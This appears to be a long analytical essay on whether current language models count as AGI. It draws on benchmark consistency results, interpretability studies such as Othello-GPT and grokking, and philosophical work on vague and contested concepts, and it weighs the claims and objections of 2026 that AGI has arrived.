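A single wrong answer could be bad luck, so some researchers repeat and vary their questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does both, using 136 families of four simple questions. It reports that the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To pass a family, however, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on repeated attempts. The five models passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

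With four attempts at each question, a model needs 16 right answers to pass a family. If its mistakes were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The top models did much better than this, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. This suggests that the models have specific weaknesses.

Most of those weaknesses involve vision. According to Rojas, errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. In one question, the model must count the pictured coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. A model that miscounts the mugs may well understand counting and steam but see the picture badly. More time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text, as one would expect if the models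 reasoned soundly from wrong information.

Testers could separate poor vision from poor understanding by describing the same scene in words. If the model then answered correctly every time, its failure on the image would suggest poor vision rather than a poor grasp of the concept.

The results are also poor evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries during May and June 2026. They also wanted questions with "shock value", which people would be surprised to see a leading model get wrong. The exam therefore collects known weak spots and can show whether later models have overcome them. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is an easier standard than 16 faultless answers.

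Even so, these failures come from the best models available in November 2026, and contamination probably did not raise the scores much, because 432 of the 544 questions are private. All five top models solved every family at least some of the time, so they were inconsistent rather than completely lacking the relevant ability. Among the other models, the gap between occasional and consistent success reached 80 percentage points.

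When testing for understanding, consistency across variations of a question matters more than consistency across repetitions. A student who solves a problem about a triangle but fails when the same triangle is turned upside down has probably learned something about the picture instead of the geometry. A student who makes one mistake in a hundred similar sums is probably just careless. The family score combines both kinds of inconsistency, so we can't tell from it alone which one a model has.

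### Looking inside the model

If too many different rules could produce the same right answers, one can also examine how a model produces them. A well-known early case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody showed it a board or told it the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. Many people took this as evidence that predicting sequences can lead a network to build a model of whatever produced them.

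Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this idea by examining what networks learn from further training. Every learner has to generalize beyond its data, and how it does so reveals its assumptions. Suppose researchers label Othello boards 0 or 1 at random, then train the network further on a few of these labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that uses the board state to generalize should give those sequences the same label, even if they weren't in the training examples, and should often give different boards different labels.

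By this standard, training on 20 million games didn't help a transformer, the type of network used in most LLMs. It scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, while a network that had never seen a game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Some other types of network did learn to treat identical boards more alike, but all of them tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right, so it had learned enough about the board for the task its designers had set.

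These results are compatible with the earlier ones because information about the board can be present in a network, and even affect its predictions, without guiding what the network learns next. By Hills's standard, a grasp of the board that doesn't carry over to closely related questions is limited at best.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had gone from something like Kepler's description of the orbits to Newton's explanation of them, in which the force between two bodies is:

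F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

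The force test may have been harder than it looks. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. The network received only positions, which Vafa and colleagues had rounded to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A planet like Jupiter moves its sun by less than one such step, so its mass would be hard to work out from the data. The comparison system that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly. The difficulty of inferring mass could explain some of the errors in the size of the force, but it doesn't explain the Othello results or why the formulas made so little use of distance.

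The experiment shows that nearly perfect prediction doesn't prove a general grasp of the subject, which matters to anyone who uses a language model's perplexity as a sign of understanding. But the network had about 109 million parameters and had been trained only on orbits. Current LLMs have been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law and write a program that applies it. A test on a small orbit model can't show whether they also use the law on unfamiliar problems.

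### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think evidence from inside LLMs supports a more favourable view. They distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear, as when a model recognises a bridge from its name, a description or a photograph. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all.

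Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity that appeared when text in various languages, or an image, referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern was strongest for that bridge, so it didn't just stand for bridges or landmarks in general. It also affected the model's output. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

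The intervention matters because it showed that changing the bridge pattern altered the model's answers. A pattern can correlate with a topic without affecting the answers, just as a car's temperature gauge tracks the engine's heat without controlling it. The result is good evidence that the model uses one internal state to handle many references to the same thing. It is weaker evidence of understanding in Hills's sense, since having a concept of a bridge doesn't mean knowing why one would collapse.

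The clearest evidence for principles comes from much smaller networks. Some memorise their training examples and do badly on anything else for a long time, then quite suddenly start getting new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. Beckmann and Queloz note that the network usually becomes simpler as this happens, apparently because it replaces many memorised cases with something more compact. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition on a dial with positions numbered 0 to 112, so that 112 + 2 gives 1. The network turned the numbers into angles and added them as rotations.

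This analysis comes close to identifying the rule. Someone who knows that the network adds rotations can predict how it will handle a sum that nobody has tried. A list of its right answers would not guarantee a correct prediction. The analysis is feasible because the network is tiny and performs only one task. Nobody can yet give a similar account of everything an LLM does when it reviews a contract.

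LLMs also seem to use many methods at once. Beckmann and Queloz report that memorised passages, simple word statistics and rough rules of thumb remain alongside the more general mechanisms. A model might therefore define a sonnet from memory but use a much less reliable process to judge whether a poem is one. This would explain a potemkin without implying that all of the model's apparent understanding is fake, though nobody has shown that this happened in the experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues.

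In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described two camps. One held that LLMs understood language in some real sense, and the other held that systems without experience of the world could not, however fluent their output. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that machines might have new forms of understanding, suited to different problems than human understanding is. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task, instead of whether LLMs as a class understand. The mechanism could differ between two questions in the same conversation, and a user who sees only the replies would struggle to tell which reply came from a general rule and which from a memorised example.

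## Whether a vague and disputed term can still be meaningful

Some critics conclude that the term AGI is meaningless because it has so many competing definitions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes one who calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports a similar view from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who points out that AI's abilities are uneven.

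### The sceptical argument

The case against the term runs as follows:

1. A scientific term is meaningful only if the people who use it agree on criteria for applying it.
2. People who use "AGI" do not agree on criteria.
3. Therefore "AGI" is not a meaningful scientific term.

The claim that people disagree about what AGI means is largely true. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about AGI to people using different definitions without saying so. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that companies tend to build their own models' best features into their definitions.

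The claim that meaning requires agreed criteria is much weaker. Astronomers had no official definition of "planet" until 2006, but in 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated an unknown planet must be, and nobody thinks his prediction was meaningless. The lack of a definition caused trouble mainly with borderline objects such as Pluto. The 2006 definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared other objects from around its orbit, and Pluto fails the last requirement.

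Biologists disagree about what a species is. One popular definition puts animals in the same species if they can breed with each other, but it doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce without mating. Biologists can still correctly say that robins and oaks belong to different species. But to say how many species of bird there are, they need to state their definition, because different definitions give different totals.

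People also compared temperatures long before they could define temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points give different readings in between, because the liquids expand differently. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, didn't propose a scale independent of any particular substance until 1848. Researchers used the word "temperature" throughout the work that led them to agree on its criteria.

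The sceptic's first premise is therefore false, although people do need agreed criteria when something depends on a yes-or-no verdict about a disputed case. The comparison with temperature also makes AGI seem a little easier to measure than it is. Early thermometers usually agreed about which of two objects was hotter, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and loses to it in another.

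### Vagueness and family resemblance

A word is vague if it has borderline cases that no further information would settle. For example, we could count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether he is bald. A man with no hair is bald, and adding one hair never seems to make a bald man stop being bald. But if we apply that rule one hair at a time, we have to call a man with 100,000 hairs bald.

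Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. On the epistemic theory, an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but nobody can know what it is. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true under every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. Both theories treat "bald" as meaningful.

On a supervaluationist view, the claim that a pocket calculator is AGI is false because every serious definition excludes it. A machine that did most office work well but forgot every conversation overnight might meet some definitions and not others, in which case the claim that it was AGI would be neither true nor false. The distinction can still be important. No particular day turns a child into an adult, but the difference matters, and legislators deal with the vagueness by setting an age.

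Definitions of "AGI" differ in what they measure as well as where they set the cut-off, so the term is less orderly than "bald". Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance fits it better. His example was the word "game". Chess has two players and a winner, patience has one player, and a child bouncing a ball off a wall can't win. These activities have overlapping similarities but no single defining feature. The word "general" is much the same. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things it can mean in machine learning, such as handling many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input. Family resemblance explains how people can use such a word without a definition, but it helps little in classifying a new system, since almost any AI system resembles AGI in some respect.

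### Replacing the word with a better one

Carnap's remedy for an inexact concept is explication, which replaces it with a more exact one suited to a particular purpose. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers cites a passage from *Moby-Dick* in which the narrator, Ishmael, insists that the whale is a fish while acknowledging its lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and the naturalist Carl Linnaeus could agree on every fact about whales and differ only over the word "fish". Linnaeus's narrower use of the word is still better for zoology, because it lets zoologists infer more about an animal, such as how it breathes.

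No single replacement for "AGI" is likely to be a clear winner, because different purposes can require opposite things of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper, points out that a regulator who wants early warning should tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a test for awarding legal rights.

### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes over words never end, even though everyone involved has respectable arguments. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. He illustrated the idea with an imaginary skittles-like championship with no points or judges, in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team concentrates on bowling fast, another on bowling straight, and each team's supporters call it the true champions. Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept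 of this kind, and "AGI" meets them to varying degrees.

| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term credits a valued achievement | Mostly, although Gubrud first used it in a warning |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including breadth, level and learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first |
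| The achievement can change in unpredictable ways | Yes. Few early definitions allowed for such jagged abilities |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Usually among researchers, less often among the public |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides plausibly improves the achievement | Partly |

Gallie used the requirement of an original example, along with the benefits of competition, to distinguish a contested concept from a confused word that covers several separate concepts. Rival democrats can all look back to a tradition that includes the French Revolution. For AGI, the best candidate for an original example is the human mind. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that people adopted the term to get back to AI's original goal. But LeCun and his co-authors reject human intelligence as the standard, and Legg and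 Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether AGI meets this requirement.

AGI seems to be partly a contested concept and partly a confused one. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both start from human cognition but weight its parts differently, much like two of Gallie's teams. An economist who counts the jobs that machines could do and a philosopher who asks whether machines understand anything mean different things by the term. Using separate words would settle their dispute without either losing anything. It would not settle the dispute over cognition, where the sides also disagree about what is worth valuing. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find incompatible values and assumptions in the definitions of AGI, and more evidence about what machines can do won't remove those.

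Competition between definitions has helped by producing tests as different as ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index, which expose different weaknesses. But Gallie warned that such a contest can do more harm than good. The technology ethicist Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when the term came into use, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative". In her view, it made researchers working on narrower problems look frivolous, although some of their work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

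### Banning the word

A dispute is verbal if it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. Chalmers takes his first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, beside it and behind it. People who disagree about the answer have nothing left to argue about once they know which meaning the others intend.

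Chalmers's test for such disputes has three steps:

1. Stop using the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one that isn't itself a verbal dispute, they disagree about more than the word. If they find none, the dispute was verbal.

He allows an exception for concepts so basic that people can't express their disagreement about them in other words, which may be true of "good". AGI is not one of these concepts, since people often define it in other words.

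After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that this view wasn't crazy, but that it revealed more about AGI than about o3. To test whether the dispute is only verbal, we can replace "AGI" with two new terms. Let AGI₁ mean a system that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks, and AGI₂ one that can also learn new skills from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a more competent version of o3 might well be AGI₁, but deny that it would be AGI₂, because it could acquire new skills only through further training. Nothing in Cowen's remark contradicts either point, so the disagreement over the label looks verbal.

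People can still have a factual disagreement about AI's consequences without using the term "AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Anyone who expects sudden mass unemployment soon after a company builds AGI disagrees with them. Cowen's remark doesn't show which side he would take.

The words that replace a disputed term sometimes need clarifying too. A reader discussing *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* on the forum LessWrong asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, since people already had the brains and lacked only the right surroundings, or never, since no one person alone in a room with a notepad could do it. People who agree to discuss what a model "can do" may still be using "can" in any of these senses.

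The test also uncovers false agreement. Two executives might both predict AGI by 2030, but one means software that does office work and the other means machines that could run a civilisation without people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "illusion of consensus".

A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers mentions contracts, laws and loaded words such as "torture", and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached commercial rights to the word "AGI". People also can't always control what their words mean to others, an objection that *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* raises against Chalmers's method. A researcher can write "AGI₁" in a paper, but a newspaper will probably drop the subscript. According to *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, if scientists defined sentience so that a robot could qualify by recognising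 itself in a mirror, many people would likely read the headlines and assume that the robot had feelings.

### Clear from a distance

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area, which is a clear destination from far away but a vague one on arrival. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes a similar comparison with New York. Travellers from another continent easily agree to buy tickets to New York, and only as they get closer do they have to choose between the state and the city, then between Brooklyn and Broadway. On this view, people argue so much about whether AGI has arrived because AI is already close enough for the differences between definitions to matter.

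Another reader objected that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, and that this doesn't show it is upon us. The objection works against anyone who treats disagreement alone as evidence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives a better reason for thinking that AI has reached the vague region. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and argues that today's best systems are inside it, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. When AI could do only one narrow thing at a time, "AGI" pointed everyone in roughly the same direction, but it can't do that now that AI is inside the cloud.

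Toner suggests naming the specific change someone expects to matter, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones are also imprecise, but it is much clearer what evidence would be relevant to each.

### Dropping the term or disciplining it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think disagreement over contested concepts, such as privacy and fairness, can be useful. They object to making AGI the goal of a whole research field, because researchers with a badly specified goal can interpret almost any result as progress towards it. "Generality" also lets researchers postpone deciding what a system is for, and engineers can't test a product under its normal operating conditions if it is supposed to work under all conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead, chosen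 with help from other disciplines and from the people the technology affects.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. But they argue that people mostly adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term would still encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it. The argument for specific goals is convincing. It is less clear how much harm the term itself does, since researchers also chase benchmark scores and neglect other disciplines in fields where nobody mentions AGI. If the field must have a single aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as open to dispute as AGI.

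Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AGI isn't a milestone under any definition. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion and its effects were immediate. They see no threshold of AI ability with comparable effects. An AI system's effects depend heavily on what people let it do. A system can't replace a medical researcher, no matter how capable it is, if society won't let it run experiments on patients. This is a strong argument against expecting one decisive day, but gradual changes can still be enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI that speeds up its own development could have sudden effects, and add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility.

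Some decisions have to be made before the dispute is settled. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, points out that governments and the largest technology companies are already making important choices based on what they think AGI will involve. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he doesn't think it matters whether models are AGI. His view is reasonable for someone choosing a tool, but it doesn't help a government interpret a company's announcement.

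*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes, as a practical compromise, that anyone who makes a public claim about AGI first specify the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and who will certify the result. Its example is the claim that a system is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim may hold if the definition requires only "many tasks", but it fails under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a system to match such an adult in every domain. A company could still declare an easy definition, but critics could then dispute that choice directly.

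### When changing the test is fair

People who think AI has come a long way often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by demanding something new whenever a machine meets the old demand. To guard against this, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that testers state the threshold in advance, record every change, keep old results interpretable, and apply new rules only to future results. ARC Prize did most of this when it replaced its first set of puzzles with a harder one, although scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

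These rules can't settle every case, because people often discover that a test is poor only when a machine passes it. Someone might have said in 1990 that only a machine with general intelligence could beat the world chess champion. After Deep Blue did so in 1997, they could fairly drop chess as a test because, as Chollet argues, a program can master it by a method that is useless for anything else. That objection would have been just as good in 1990, if they had thought of it. It would be evasive to replace chess with Go, and then Go with poker, without identifying what was wrong with the previous test. An honest critic also admits that they were wrong about chess, says what result would now convince them, and applies the new standard to people as well.

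Enthusiasts can also make the definition of AGI easier to meet. Science News reports that AGI once included physical tasks such as fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently some have counted only the economically valuable ones. A paralysed person can be as intelligent as anyone else, which is a better reason to drop physical tasks than slow progress in robotics, and it applied equally before robotics fell behind. No similar argument supports dropping tasks that nobody pays for.

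## Rival verdicts on present systems

Several well-placed people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, and others who had studied the same models replied that it hadn't. Some of them disagree about what the models can do, while others agree about that but apply different standards or mean different things by "AGI".

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, now that no contract depended on it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts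 disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Astra probably did not meet that definition. It completed 21% of the Remote Labor Index, and a system that outperformed people at most paid work would presumably complete far more.

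Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already declared AGI once that year, when he cited the popularity of AI agents. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but a product's popularity is weak evidence of its intelligence.

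On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. But many of the proposed tests were unrelated to such benchmarks, including Turing's imitation game, for which the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain. The Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so its comparison neither confirms nor refutes the claims.

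The Society also asked which system a claim of AGI is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The whole achievement can count as evidence that OpenAI has AGI, but only the formalising and checking can count as evidence that Astra is AGI.

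A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, questions whether "an LLM" is a single thing. The commenter argues that Kant and Marx were plainly two people, but that only convention separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation with a model from another. This is a good reason to specify the model and harness in any claim about AGI, but a weak reason to deny that models can be intelligent, since rivers flow even though people decide by convention where one ends and another begins.

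### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case that AGI has arrived came seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the leading language models of the time already had general intelligence. The other two co-authors were David Danks and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments). The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science.

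Chen and colleagues started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They refined this to "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in those domains. They gave no exact threshold for "sufficient" and relied instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

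They also said that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every domain, work like a human brain or surpass people, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California. She describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and it includes GPT-4.5's score of 73% in a Turing test. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and thought it unfair to demand the third, which few people reach.

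Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge each other's general intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. Machines should face the same standard.
3. Leading models show at least as much breadth and depth as people expect of each other.
4. Therefore, leading models have general intelligence.

Judging intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation. When a student solves unfamiliar problems in physics, law and French, she might be copying or guessing, but intelligence usually explains her success better. The same inference works for a machine only if no rival explanation is better, and critics of Chen and colleagues often propose such an explanation.

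Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had announced the arrival of AGI much earlier, in a 2023 essay. Musser explains that they based this claim on LLMs' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering it. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, but he thinks LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. His standard requires breadth but hardly any depth, so a model that attempted almost everything and did most of it badly could still qualify, though Chen and colleagues would exclude it.

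### Objections about what models lack

Philosophers responded quickly to the *Nature* argument, many of them in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Several thought the argument dismissed real shortcomings too easily.

One shortcoming is that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues accept this, but compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered accurately whenever someone asked. The philosopher Will Conner thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The history of the term gives him some support. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book required "autonomous self-control", although Gubrud's older definition did not. The oracle is therefore AGI by Gubrud's definition but not by Goertzel and Pennachin's, and learning more about oracles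 would not settle which definition is right.

A related question is whether models can do anything intentionally. A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that a skill differs from a habit because a skilled person does one thing in order to achieve another, and represents what they are doing in that way. An experienced painter and a child might make the same movements, but only the painter's movements show skill. The commenter sees no reason in principle why an AI agent couldn't meet this condition, whether or not it is conscious.

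Models also lack bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his. Daniel Story, another philosopher, objects that they have changed their definition. They first defined AGI informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. If some of these tasks involve controlling a body, the alien would be intelligent without meeting that definition. Story is right about the change, but they can repair the argument by dropping the informal definition and keeping the one based on breadth and depth. Conner adds that Hawking did have a body and acted on his own initiative, so he is a poor example of a mind without either.

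Chen and colleagues reply that false statements, or "hallucinations", are becoming rarer and that people also have false memories, which they assert confidently. Elisa Freschi answers on Daily Nous that models make mistakes completely unlike people's. Another commenter suggests a test of the difference. A philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers might be weak, and one could check whether her errors occur there. The commenter predicts that a model's errors would be unpredictable. The disagreement is factual, and the answer could change from one model to the next.

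The dispute about learning is harder to settle by testing. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, though, the faster learner is more intelligent. A commenter on Leiter Reports proposes comparing machines with people only when both use the same amount of energy and space. Without such a limit, they write, we might fire a projectile from a huge cannon, compare its path with a bird's, and announce that we had achieved flight. But the projectile does travel through the air, and if the aim is to get over a wall, its inefficiency doesn't matter much.

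Chen and colleagues set a low bar for world models, counting a system as having one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan observes that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room, where the man could answer "what if" questions correctly without understanding them. The conflict matters only if general intelligence requires understanding.

### Whether models only recombine

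Many critics hold that models can only interpolate between examples they have seen, not extrapolate beyond them. If so, a model's success on tests would be a poor guide to how it handles anything new.

A reply on Leiter Reports argues that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation breaks down for data with many features. Suppose someone records one measurement for each of 100 objects. The measurement of a new object from the same source has about a 98% chance (99/101) of falling between the smallest and largest recorded. With 1,000 independent measurements per object, the chance that all of the new object's measurements fall within the old ranges is (99/101)^1000, or about two in a billion. Text has a huge number of features, so by this standard nearly every new input requires extrapolation. Critics who say that models only recombine old material therefore need a more precise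 account of what counts as new.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus applied the objection to mathematics. They accepted that models had solved some open problems posed by Paul Erdős. But they argued, citing Terence Tao, that these solutions mostly came from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

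The point about obscurity was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis, which many excellent mathematicians had tried to solve. The point about recombination is harder to assess, because human mathematicians also combine known techniques, and a new combination can be a major discovery. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count as novel, the critics should describe a result that would.

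### Whether a machine's origin changes the evidence

Other critics accept what the models can do but deny that it justifies the conclusion we would draw if a person did the same. Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, relies partly on a lookup table like Block's. He also compares judging intelligence to recognising fruit. A glance is usually enough in a grocer's shop, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should likewise make us more cautious about judging it intelligent.

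Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters, but a shopper who suspects an imitation can cut the fruit open, and testers can likewise set new problems or examine a model's internal activity. His argument supports stricter tests rather than a permanent refusal to draw conclusions. He also writes that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output needn't be larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

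In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines altogether. Vannacci argues that intelligence has no rival as an explanation of human behaviour, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces that behaviour, whereas the statistical optimisation of token prediction is already a sufficient explanation of what LLMs do. On this view, establishing AGI would take evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

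No computer program could meet that condition, because its code, settings, input and any random numbers fully account for its output, however intelligent the program is. People might fail too if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, yet nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent. Token prediction is also only a partial explanation. It describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the model finds the next step of a proof, much as natural selection explains why people have brains but not how someone plays chess.

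Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accuses Chen and colleagues of circular reasoning. He argues that developers design LLMs to show the outward signs of thought, so those signs can't be used as evidence of thought. This is a serious problem for conversational tests, since developers do train models to sound like people, but less so for tasks where sounding right isn't enough. Salvaggio grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. His better examples are tasks such as consoling a lonely person, where he thinks the words matter less than the presence of someone who means them.

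Quattrociocchi and colleagues also warn against relying on behaviour. They mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including new ones, although nobody would credit pigeons with flexible reasoning. In an experiment they describe, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently.

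Both examples show that narrow tests can mislead, but neither shows that behaviour is uninformative. The researchers found the difference between people and models by looking at more of their behaviour, including how confident they were. The pigeons would fail almost any other test of reasoning, whereas the case for LLMs rests on success at many different tasks.

Their historical argument has weaknesses too. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and describe economic definitions as a recent departure from the term's original, cognitive meaning. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work. They also cite Legg and Hutter to support their case against judging intelligence by performance, although Legg and Hutter's measure is based only on how well an agent performs.

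### What the sceptics say is missing

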